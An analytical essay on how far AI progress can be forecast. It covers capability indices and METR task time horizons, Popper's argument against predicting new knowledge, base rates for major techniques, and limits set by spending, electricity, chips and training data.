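A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability, *C*, equals the benchmark's difficulty, *D*. Fitting all the results together puts easy and hard benchmarks on one scale, even if no model has taken all of them. Only the difference between *C* and *D* affects the score, so the scale's zero point and unit size are conventions, as on a thermometer.

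Epoch AI estimates that the index has risen 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report in the Russian outlet iXBT. The two trends would be hard to tell apart on a one-year chart. Naam quotes a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the task length at 80% success on METR's tests. By that rule, ten years at 14 points a year means 28 doublings, or about 270-million-fold growth in task length, while 16.4 points a year means about 7.5-billion-fold growth.

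The starting year also matters. If scores rose only as fast as they did before the apparent acceleration in April 2024, they would gain about 75 points in a decade instead of 140. By the same rule, a 75-point gain corresponds to about 33,000-fold growth.

It isn't clear what a score 140 points above today's would mean. If a model gets full marks on every benchmark, any sufficiently large value of *C* fits its results equally well. Epoch AI would have to add harder tests that current models partly solve, link them to the old ones, and do this many times over the decade. Scores in 2036 would then depend on tests nobody has written yet and on what their writers consider worth testing.

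Even today the ECI leaves out a good deal. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, on tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

Individual benchmarks stay useful for even less time. Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of its collection of mathematics problems, in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5% of the problems. About 14 months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed 98% on a corrected version. A 2025 forecast of a 60% score in 2035 would have been precise and easy to check, but useless as a guide to progress over the decade.

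The ARC-AGI tests consist of puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge. The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 a year later. The best model at the time scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3. By September 2026 OpenAI was reporting 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's own software managing what the model keeps in view. The same model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software, so the amount of progress measured over those six months depends on the set-up.

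### Exponential or S-curve?

Every benchmark score follows an S-curve because it cannot exceed 100%, so a score that levels off is not evidence that AI itself is approaching a limit. The task time horizon has no built-in maximum, so a slowdown in it would be more informative, but very hard to detect early.

Suppose a quantity *y* follows an S-curve with a ceiling *L*:

*y* = *L* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)))

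The logistic S-curve *y* = *L*/(1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀))), with ceiling *L*, is almost identical to the exponential *L*e^(*r*(*t* − *t*₀)) long before its midpoint, *t*₀. The ratio of the S-curve to the exponential is 1 − *y*/*L*, so the S-curve falls below the exponential by the fraction of the ceiling it has reached. It is 10% lower at a tenth of the ceiling and 50% lower at half the ceiling.

METR's interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, about a factor of two either side of its estimate. A model halfway to the ceiling would still be roughly within that margin of the exponential. A forecaster with data on several models could detect the slowdown somewhat sooner, but fitting an exponential with a slightly lower growth rate could hide part of it. If the doubling time starts at four months, going from a tenth of the ceiling to half of it takes only about 13 months, so a forecaster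 would have little warning.

If one forecaster puts the ceiling at ten times today's value and another puts it at ten thousand times, their curves differ today by about 10%, which no existing measurement could detect. In ten years they differ a thousandfold. METR makes the same point in defence of its exponential fit, noting that when only the early part of an S-curve is available, small changes in the data produce very different ceilings. METR also sees no sign of slowing in the task time horizon. But both curves predict no visible slowdown at this stage, so the case for a ceiling has to come from physical and financial limits.

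Growth faster than exponential is just as hard to identify. For models up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Since then, the debate has shifted to whether the rate has changed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that it has at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's own capability index has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

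That estimate includes models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, based on public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, without a change in its rate, though he always doubted this view. METR also acknowledges that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to the normal pace would look like an acceleration. Outsiders cannot settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

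### Where the measures agree

People who extrapolate these trends can accept nearly all of this and still defend forecasts of a year or two. The recent rates are not so far apart:

| Measure | Doubling time | Growth in 1 year | Growth in 2 years | Growth in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, models since 2023 | 4.3 months | 7× | 48× | 250 million× |
| METR's November update, as reported | 3.6 months | 10× | 100× | 11 billion× |
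| ECI, converted by Naam's rule of thumb | 4.3 months | 7× | 49× | 270 million× |
| OpenAI's research tasks, 50% success | 5 months | 5× | 28× | 16 million× |

The forecasts differ by a factor of about two after one year and less than four after two years, but by nearly 700 after ten. METR has found similar exponential trends in other kinds of work, although the task lengths vary a great deal.

A real forecast also partly supports the extrapolators. METR's March 2025 paper estimated a doubling time of seven months and noted that the trend might have sped up in 2024. At seven months per doubling, task time horizons should have grown 2.4-fold over the next nine months, but METR (2026) reported in January that they had grown about sixfold. Extrapolation correctly predicted continued growth but underestimated its speed, and a forecast of a plateau would have been further off.

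The agreement among the four measures is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Naam's rule of thumb comes from METR's results, so it partly builds in the match between the ECI and the task time horizon. All four measures also follow models from the same few companies, and they agree much less when the forecast is for 80% reliability on ordinary research work. Still, only a sudden change would make all of them badly wrong within a year. METR found no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about those obstacles several times during the investigation and said it was not confident in the conclusion.

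## Can techniques that nobody has invented yet be forecast?

A forecast of ten or twenty years has to assume something about methods that don't exist yet, and these can matter a great deal. A forecaster in 2012 could not have described the transformer, which Google published in 2017 and which nearly all leading language models used within about five years.

### Popper's argument

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that predicting the course of human history is logically impossible. His target was historicism, the idea that social scientists can discover laws of history and use them to foretell the future. Karl Marx claimed to do this when he predicted that capitalism would give way to socialism. *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, an essay critical of forecasts about humanity's distant future, quotes Popper's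 summary of the argument, which has five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Nobody can therefore predict the course of history.
4. There can therefore be no theory of history that supports predictions as theoretical physics does.
5. Historicism therefore has an impossible aim.

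Popper regarded step 2 as decisive and nearly self-evident, because people cannot know today what they will only find out tomorrow. Anyone who could have fully described the transformer in 2012 would have invented it five years before it appeared. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from population growth and a limited food supply. Malthus used the best knowledge of his day, but he could not account for what people would later learn about growing food.

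Popper accepted that step 2 could not rest on self-evidence alone, and elsewhere he offered a formal proof using a technique he credited to Alan Turing. Its conclusion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, is that no predictor, human or otherwise, can scientifically predict its own future results. Roughly, a machine that tries to calculate its next discovery cannot finish before it has made the discovery. An outsider with a faster machine might be able to predict the discovery in time, but there is no such outsider for a whole society.

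Step 2 covers all growth of knowledge, but Popper's reason for it applies only to the content of that knowledge. A patent office can estimate how many applications it will receive next year without knowing what is in any of them. A forecaster cannot name the technique that will replace the transformer, but the argument doesn't rule out estimating how often such techniques arrive or how much they add in total. Mises Wire describes a looser version of this reply, that people may get a general idea of future knowledge without its details. In *Popper vs macrohistory*, a talk to the Oxford Karl Popper Society, Sandberg (2021) argues that the critique goes too far and considers how to study the long-range future in a way that evidence could still prove wrong. Forecasts of how many major techniques will arrive can meet that standard if the forecaster defines "major" beforehand.

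Popper's argument does not rule out predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions, which he thought typical of natural science. Unconditional predictions, such as the date of an eclipse, work only for systems that are isolated, stationary and recurrent. The solar system comes close to this, but society doesn't. Scaling laws are conditional in Popper's sense, since they predict a model's loss if developers train it with a given amount of compute and a given method. They don't predict whether anyone will pay for the training run or still use that method in ten years.

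### Steady trends and unforeseen inventions

Popper also objected to extrapolation. Unlike a scientific law, which holds everywhere, a trend can stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change, so he thought no unconditional prediction could rest on one. The essay on longtermism applies this objection to forecasts that use Moore's law to estimate when a given budget will buy as much computation as a human brain performs.

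The main argument that progress can be forecast without foreseeing new techniques is that Moore's law stayed steady for five decades while the techniques behind it changed. Chipmakers replaced aluminium wiring with copper in the late 1990s, moved to fin-shaped transistors from about 2011, and began using extreme ultraviolet light to print circuits in large volumes around 2019. Someone extrapolating the trend in 1975 didn't need to foresee any of these changes. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts also support this argument, since the errors grew in a regular way across 53 technologies. A forecaster can therefore use a trend without treating it as a law, as long as there is good evidence of how large the errors in such forecasts usually are.

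Moore's law makes forecasting look slightly more reliable than it is, because the chip industry published roadmaps and planned its research to keep up with them, so the forecast helped to bring about the result. (McDonough describes the opposite effect with Marx, whose account of capitalism's faults gave capitalists a chance to correct them.) Some other chip trends ended, such as the rise in processor clock speeds, which lasted for decades and then stalled in the mid-2000s because faster chips ran too hot.

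Trends are steadier when many separate improvements contribute to them. If an average of *n* improvements of similar size arrive independently each decade, their total typically varies by about 1/√*n* of its average. That is 10% with 100 improvements and 71% with two. Whether AI progress will be as steady as Moore's law therefore depends partly on how many inventions it has come from.

### How much came from the transformer?

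The best available breakdown comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who accounted for a 3,360-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at the training budgets of 2023:

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of the gain (logarithmic scale) |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Rebalancing data and model size (Chinchilla) | 3.7× | 16% |
| Smaller changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6× | 12% |

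Researchers trained three kinds of small language model: an LSTM, a modern transformer, and a "retro" transformer with four later improvements reversed. The two transformers improved with extra compute at nearly the same rate, while the LSTM improved more slowly. To reach one level of performance, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer, and to reach a better level it needed 29 times as much. Most of the smaller changes saved less than half the compute.

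In one projection, ten times the compute roughly doubles the transformer's advantage. Some of the smooth rise in efficiency after 2017 therefore came from growing compute budgets, and that part isn't evidence that new techniques arrive at a steady rate.

Gundlach and colleagues think AI progress consists of long periods of refinement interrupted by rare changes of architecture, and that further progress may require new architectures. If they are right, AI progress is less like Moore's law than AI's smooth curves suggest.

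New techniques are also hard to recognise because small experiments may not show how well they work at scale, so the next major one could already be in print without anyone knowing its importance. A modern transformer trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP used about 87% less compute than an LSTM needed for the same performance. That saving was useful but gave little idea of how the design would perform at a million times that scale. Some methods might even do worse than existing ones in small experiments and better in large ones, so researchers with small budgets would discard them.

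There are good reasons to be cautious about the 72%. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, about a six-thousandth as many as GPT-3, so the 352-fold gain is extrapolated a long way from the difference between two slopes. When Gundlach and colleagues changed that difference by up to 25% in either direction, the two large changes still accounted for most of the gain. But researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The team also ran no experiments on training data and left out the post-training methods behind reasoning models.

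They could not explain the remaining 6.5-fold difference between their total and the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had calculated. Many small improvements may account for some of it, but even if they accounted for all of it, the transformer's share would fall only to about 59%.

### A forecast based on past turnover

In January 2019, MIT Technology Review tried to forecast AI techniques from their history (Hao, 2019, *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*). The magazine downloaded the abstracts of every paper in the AI section of a large online archive and counted the words in them. Words such as "logic" and "rule" had become rarer as researchers gave up trying to write down all human knowledge as rules, and "data" and "network" had become more common. Neural networks had pulled ahead of other machine-learning methods in the early 2010s, and reinforcement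 learning had been rising for a few years.

Hao then looked further back. Neural networks had dominated in the late 1950s and the 1960s, symbolic methods in the 1970s, and hand-written rules in the 1980s. Bayesian networks followed in the 1990s, support vector machines in the 2000s, and neural networks again in the 2010s. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told her that the 2020s should be no different, so the era of deep learning might soon end. He said that if anyone could answer the question of what would come next, he wanted to patent the answer, which is more or less Popper's step 2.

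By late 2026, nothing had replaced deep learning. The leading systems are still neural networks trained by gradient descent, which calculates how each parameter affects the error and adjusts them all slightly to reduce it. Nearly everything around that procedure has changed. Developers now pre-train models on large amounts of text, adjust them according to people's rankings of their answers, and use reinforcement learning to teach them to reason at length. The transformer was already 19 months old when the article appeared, but it is a kind of neural network, so counting such broad terms could not identify it.

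The article was right about the growing importance of reinforcement learning, but researchers used it to improve neural networks rather than to replace them. The forecast of turnover was also weaker than it looked, because the archive's AI section goes back only to 1993 and most of the six-decade pattern came from a general history of the field, not from the 16,625 papers.

Suppose the pattern is nevertheless real, and the leading method changes about once a decade. If the changes come at random, the chance of none in a given decade is e⁻¹, or 37%, so deep learning's survival is only mild evidence against the pattern. The history supported a forecast like "deep learning has perhaps a one-in-three chance of lasting through the 2020s", which would have been more useful than suggesting that it would soon be replaced.

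Hao also notes that many of these techniques date from the 1950s and have gone in and out of favour since. This weakens Popper's argument as applied to AI, because researchers may already be able to describe the technique that matters most in 2036. The new knowledge would be the discovery that it works.

### A base rate for major techniques

Forecasters can use the rate at which past techniques arrived to estimate the chance of new ones, even if they can't say what those will be. Suppose two major techniques arrived between 2012 and 2022, such as the transformer and Chinchilla's rebalancing of model size and training data. If the true rate were exactly two per decade and arrivals were independent, the chance of none in the next ten years would be e⁻², or about 14%.

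But two events don't fix the rate very well, since a true rate of one or four a decade could easily have produced the same count. A common way to allow for this is to give the rate a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for quantities that cannot be negative. Its shape parameter is the observed count plus a half, where the half represents having little idea of the rate beforehand. With a count of two, the shape is 2.5, and for the next *t* years the model gives

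expected number = 2.5 × *t*/10

variance = expected number × (1 + *t*/10)

chance of none = (10 / (10 + *t*))^2.5

Over ten years the forecaster should expect 2.5 major techniques, with a standard deviation of 2.2 and an 18% chance of none. Over twenty years the forecaster should expect 5, with a standard deviation of 3.9 and a 6% chance of none. In Forethought's essay, Toby Ord argues informally for a compatible view, that AI's core technologies will probably have changed in major ways by 2035, since there were no large language models nine years before the essay. The formula gives an 80% chance of at least one major technique in nine years.

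These numbers depend heavily on what counts as major:

| What counts as major | Number, 2012–2022 | Expected in 10 years | Chance of none in 10 years | Expected in 20 years | Chance of none in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A replacement for neural networks trained by gradient descent | 0 | 0.5 | 71% | 1 | 58% |
| A new general-purpose architecture | 1 | 1.5 | 35% | 3 | 19% |
| The transformer and Chinchilla's rebalancing | 2 | 2.5 | 18% | 5 | 6% |
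| Those two, plus ResNet's shortcuts, large-scale pre-training on text and training on people's rankings | 5 | 5.5 | 2% | 11 | 0.2% |

One forecaster may say that a new technique is nearly certain within ten years and another that it is unlikely, and both may be right because they are using different rows of the table. The estimates also depend on the period counted. The top row gives a 71% chance that neural networks will remain dominant for ten years, whereas the longer history of turnover gave 37%. Starting the count just after AlexNet leaves out the largest change, and starting just before it adds one change to every row.

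The formula also assumes a constant rate. More researchers and larger experiments should raise it, and so might AI systems that do research, while a shortage of easy ideas would lower it. There have been too few major techniques to tell which effect is stronger.

A count of techniques also leaves out how much each one contributes. At 2023 budgets, the two in Gundlach and colleagues' breakdown raised efficiency by an average of about 1.6 orders of magnitude each. If future techniques contributed the same, a standard deviation of 2.2 techniques would be about 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of roughly 3,000. Farmer and Lafond's method gave a factor of 11 to 46 for efficiency over the same ten years. The larger figure has a very weak basis because it relies on an average of two techniques, but if efficiency advances in a few large steps, a method that treats it as a smooth trend could badly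 understate the uncertainty.

### Waiting for something that has never happened

Counting doesn't work for an event that has never happened and would happen only once. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), addresses this problem for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. According to Epoch AI's guide to the model, the report treats each year since the field began in 1956 as a failed trial, with the same unknown chance of producing AGI every year.

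The simplest way to estimate that chance is Laplace's rule of succession. After *n* failures and no successes, it gives the next trial a 1/(*n* + 2) probability of success. If each year without AGI counts as a failure, there had been 64 by 2020, and the rule implies a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But if we apply the rule at the start of the field, it gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten years, which is absurd.

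Davidson considers such problems severe and replaces the rule with a wider family. The forecaster chooses the chance of success in the first trial, *f*, by looking at other ambitious research goals. In the simplest case, the chance for the next trial after *n* failures is then

*P* = 1 / (*n* + 1/*f*)

Laplace's rule is the special case where *f*, the first-year chance of success, is one half. Given no AGI by 2020, a first-year chance of 1 in 100 leads to about a 9% chance of AGI by 2036, 1 in 300 leads to about 4%, and 1 in 1,000 leads to 1.5%. The forecaster also chooses when the trials began, what counts as a trial, and a number of "virtual successes", which controls how quickly repeated failure lowers the estimate. Davidson tried counting researcher-years or computation instead of calendar years, which raises the chance of early success because both have grown fast. His central estimate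 was about 8% by 2036, with other plausible choices giving 1% to 18%. A shorter account, *Report on semi-informative priors* (2021), gives 20% by 2100, with a range of 5% to 35%.

The method is consistent with Popper's restriction because it doesn't require a description of how anyone will build AGI. Critics object that AI research never had a clear first trial, so nobody can sensibly give that trial a probability. This objection is serious because, as the table of inputs shows, raising *f* from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 multiplies the answer for 2036 by six, and the record of failures does little to show which value is right.

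Signs of progress also don't directly affect the model's estimate. For a forecaster who started with 1 in 300 and thinks that nobody has built AGI yet, six more years without success lower the yearly chance from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370. GPT-4 and the reasoning models arrived in those years, but they can affect the calculation only if it includes researcher numbers or compute. Davidson's result is therefore a prior, a starting estimate that a forecaster should adjust with more specific evidence. So much of that evidence has appeared since 2021 that the prior now deserves much less weight than it did then.

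### How often does technology jump?

A new technique matters more to a long forecast if it produces a sudden jump in progress. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* looked for such jumps in the history of technology, measuring each by how many years of progress at the previous rate happened at once. Of 38 trends in 21 case studies, 20 had at least one jump of 10 years or more, and 15 had at least one of 100 years or more.

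Those figures include cases where the earlier trend was unclear. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), an update covering 37 of the trends, kept only events that abruptly and clearly departed from past progress. Ten events produced large jumps by this stricter test, and five more produced moderate ones. Since jumps of a century's progress have happened, forecasters shouldn't treat them as impossible.

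AI Impacts chose cases where people suspected discontinuous progress, so its figure of 20 out of 38 overstates how often technologies jump. The study does not provide a base rate for technologies in general.

Whether a new technique counts as a jump also depends on the measure. Fission releases millions of times as much energy per kilogram as a chemical explosive, and by that measure nuclear weapons were one of the clearest jumps in history. But the first bombs were comparable to conventional ones in explosive power per dollar. The relevant measure depends on whether the forecaster cares about cost or about what has become possible at all.

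Measuring jumps in years can also hide important techniques when a field is already moving fast. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 2017 budgets, the transformer was worth about a 77-fold gain over the LSTM. At their average rate for the whole period, 2.1-fold a year, a gain that size takes about six years, so the transformer wouldn't count even as a moderate jump. But that average includes the transformer itself. The smaller changes alone gave 2.6-fold in eleven years, and at that pace a 77-fold gain would have taken about fifty years. The lack of obvious jumps in a chart of AI progress is therefore poor evidence that no single technique mattered.

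### Does scale matter more than ideas?

Some researchers think forecasters worry too much about new techniques. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that can use more computation have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers spent years encoding expert knowledge in their systems, but systems that relied on large-scale search or learning later overtook those systems. If this pattern continues, a forecaster should pay most attention to how much computation will be available.

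Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, thinks language models will not reach human-level intelligence however large they become. He argues that a system needs to learn how the physical world works and plan with that knowledge, and that predicting text is a poor way to acquire it. If he is right, extrapolating the compute used by language models can help forecast how they will improve, but not when AI will reach human-level intelligence, the milestone most people ask about.

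Sutton's and LeCun's positions are closer than they appear. Sutton's argument favours methods that scale, but it doesn't imply that those of the 2020s are the best methods, and he has doubted that language models are. LeCun's preferred systems would still be neural networks trained by gradient descent on large amounts of data, so his approach belongs with new architectures in the table of major techniques, not with replacements for neural networks.

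The breakdown by Gundlach and colleagues partly supports each side. Without the transformer, developers in 2023 would have needed hundreds of times as much compute to reach the same performance, so ideas clearly mattered. But most of the transformer's advantage appeared only because budgets had grown vastly. Their measure also covers only how well a model predicts text, which LeCun considers insufficient. The experiments therefore cannot show whether scaling today's methods will reach human-level intelligence.

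The base-rate model can at least translate the disagreement into probabilities. Let *q* be the chance that any given major technique is the one needed to get past the limits LeCun describes. Using the count of two per decade, the chance that it arrives within *t* years is

1 − (1 + *qt*/10)^−2.5

If one in five major techniques would be enough, the chance of getting one that works is 37% within ten years and 57% within twenty. If one in two would be enough, the chances are 64% and 82%. So someone who agrees with LeCun that a new approach is necessary could still think it more likely than not to arrive within twenty years. To think it very unlikely, they would need to believe that major techniques are rarer than the past decade suggests, or that hardly any of them would help. Someone who thinks present methods are enough can ignore these chances, but their forecast then depends almost entirely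 on how far developers can keep scaling.

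## Can computing power, money and data keep growing as they did?

Spending on computing cannot outgrow the economy for ever. After their first-quarter results in 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, 77% more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Much of this pays for data centres and their chips. By October the plans had hardly changed, at $720–740 billion (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*).

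The world's yearly output is roughly $120 trillion. If the four companies' spending kept growing 77% a year, it would pass that figure in about nine years:

$725 billion × 1.77⁹ ≈ $124 trillion

This is impossible, so the growth must slow. The calculation doesn't show when, because nobody knows what share of the economy AI could take. The four companies now spend about 0.6% of world output.

| Ceiling on yearly spending | Amount | Years to reach it at 77% growth |
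|---|---|---|
| 1% of world output | $1.2 trillion | 0.9 |
| 5% | $6 trillion | 3.7 |
| 25%, roughly all the world's investment | $30 trillion | 6.5 |
| 100% | $120 trillion | 8.9 |

Doubling the ceiling adds only 1.2 years, so even someone who assumes a very high ceiling should expect spending to grow much more slowly for most of a twenty-year forecast.

If spending grew more slowly, so would computing power. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. This matches the combined effect of spending growing 77% a year and chips giving about 40% more computation per dollar each year (1.77 × 1.4 ≈ 2.5). If spending stayed flat, the capacity added each year would grow only about 1.4-fold annually, or 29-fold in a decade instead of about 9,500-fold.

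### Who pays for the next step?

Until recently the largest companies could pay for all this from their own income. In June 2026 Epoch AI estimated that capital spending at five of them was growing about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow was growing only 23%. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that on those trends spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter.

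Spending overtook operating cash flow on schedule. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent $496.7 billion and took in $498 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, a report on the Turkish site hisse.net. In the same period a year earlier, they spent $257.4 billion and took in $401.7 billion. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta spent a combined $45.2 billion more than their operations brought in, according to Financial Times figures cited in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. If the two growth rates continued, spending would be twice the cash coming in by late 2028.

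Lenders and shareholders have to cover the difference, and they may refuse. The four companies lost almost $900 billion of market value after publishing their third-quarter results. But large technology companies can still borrow. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that five of them sold $218 billion of bonds in nine months, and cites a Bank of America estimate that capital spending could reach $1.16 trillion in 2027.

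Financial analysts expect capital spending by hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, to level off after 2027. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending of $777 billion in 2026 and $1.1 trillion in 2027, then no more than about $1.2 trillion a year up to 2030. The analysts' record gives little reason to trust this plateau. Their consensus for 2026 rose by about half between January and July of that year, from about $485 billion to about $730 billion, according to The Next Web (2026).

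### Electricity and chips

Even with unlimited money, developers would need enough electricity, chips and data. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) estimated the largest training run that each would allow by the end of the decade:

| Constraint | Largest training run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electricity at one site (1–5 gigawatts) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Electricity across several US sites (2–45 gigawatts) | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
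| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Unavoidable delays within a run | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, ten thousand times GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030. The largest run it knows of is xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If training compute grew fivefold a year, it would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 400 times Grok 4's, by early 2029. A ten-year forecast made in 2026 also has to cover the seven years after that, which Epoch AI's study doesn't.

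Epoch AI expected electricity to limit growth first. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 27 megawatts, and the 2030 run would use about 5,000 times as much computation. Epoch AI expected more efficient chips to cut the power needed 4-fold, lower-precision arithmetic 2-fold, and longer runs 3-fold. This leaves about 200 times Llama's power, or around 6 gigawatts. American power stations produce 477 gigawatts on average, so the country has enough electricity, but few places can supply 6 gigawatts to one customer. According to Epoch AI, the largest known AI data centre has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion.

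Data-centre construction has been fast. By Epoch AI's count, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The 2024 study projected about 30 gigawatts for all AI data centres in the United States in 2030. That projection now looks low, because Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that AI computing worldwide was already drawing tens of gigawatts by July 2026.

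The main bottlenecks in chip supply in 2025 were not the processors themselves but high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and advanced packaging, which joins the two, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI had estimated that a single training run in 2030 could use the equivalent of 100 million H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023. In January 2026 the world had the equivalent of just over 15 million, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. If that stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would reach about 590 million by January 2030, and the 100-million-chip run would need about a sixth of it.

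Leading developers' computing power has so far grown faster than the world's supply because they have taken a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If their compute grew fourfold a year and the world's grew 2.5-fold, their share would rise from a quarter to the whole supply in about three years. After that, their compute could grow no faster than the chip industry could expand the supply.

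### Longer waits

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) revised the optimistic picture of the year before. It accepts that enormous clusters are possible but argues that investors won't pay for them all at once. They will pay for perhaps a tenfold expansion, wait to see what it earns, and then decide about the next. Each expansion takes longer than the last:

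| What the developer must do | Investment | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Build a data centre | about $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Build a new chip factory | about $300 billion | 4–5 years |

This estimate implies that every tenfold increase adds about a year to the wait. OpenAI had over $15 billion of compute in 2025, and that was growing about 2.2-fold a year. Simple extrapolation puts its first trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer waits push that back to about 2035. Epoch AI says the effect could be half as large. Urgency can also shorten a wait considerably, as when xAI built its first large data centre in 122 days instead of the normal one to two years.

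The leading developers' spending shows no sign of the slowdown yet. Epoch AI now finds OpenAI's spending on compute growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. But companies ordered much of this capacity a year or more ago, and the argument is mainly about the larger increases that come next.

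### Training data and the length of a run

Training data runs out more slowly than compute grows, because a developer who enlarges the model and the text together needs only √10, or about 3.2, times as much text for ten times the compute. If developers use *r* tokens (pieces of text) per parameter, the earlier formula for training compute, *C*, gives the number of tokens they need, *D*:

*D* = √(*rC*/6)

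A 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP training run needs about 115 trillion tokens at the ratio DeepMind found for Chinchilla, about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, argues that 240 tokens per parameter may suit today's models better, since they activate only part of the network for each token. The same run would then need 400 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, holds perhaps 240 trillion before quality filtering.

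Developers can reuse text, and the post cites research finding little harm from up to about five repetitions. Five passes through the archive would give 1,200 trillion tokens, enough for about 3.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP at the higher ratio. If training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, it would reach that in early 2028. This is one of the more pessimistic estimates. Epoch AI's 2024 study put the whole indexed web at 500 trillion words and estimated that images, audio and video could triple the supply. Models can also write training material, though nobody knows how far that can replace human text.

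Training runs can't keep getting longer either, as explained earlier. Once their length stops growing 1.4-fold a year, annual growth in compute falls from fivefold to about 3.6-fold (5/1.4). Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* notes that developers could compensate by adding chips faster or connecting several sites. Google and OpenAI have already trained models across more than one cluster.

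Adding chips to a training run eventually stops helping, because the chips spend more and more of their time exchanging results. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that this problem starts at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which the current trend would reach in late 2027. It also describes a "latency wall" at 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, which arises because training steps must follow one another and each takes a minimum time however many chips share the work. Developers can process more text in each step, but past a certain point the extra text improves the model very little.

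### From slower compute to slower capability

The forecasting model that Whitfill and colleagues built, mentioned earlier, translates a slowdown in compute into task time horizons. They assume that a system's task time horizon depends on its effective compute, and that algorithmic efficiency, *A*, improves through experiments that use compute *E*:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

A positive *β* means that ideas get harder to find as methods improve, and *λ* measures how much running more experiments helps. For *A* to grow at a constant percentage rate, *A*^*β* must grow as fast as *E*^*λ*. Efficiency therefore eventually grows at *λ*/*β* times the growth rate of experimental compute. Since both parts of effective compute now follow the compute budget, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the task time horizon.

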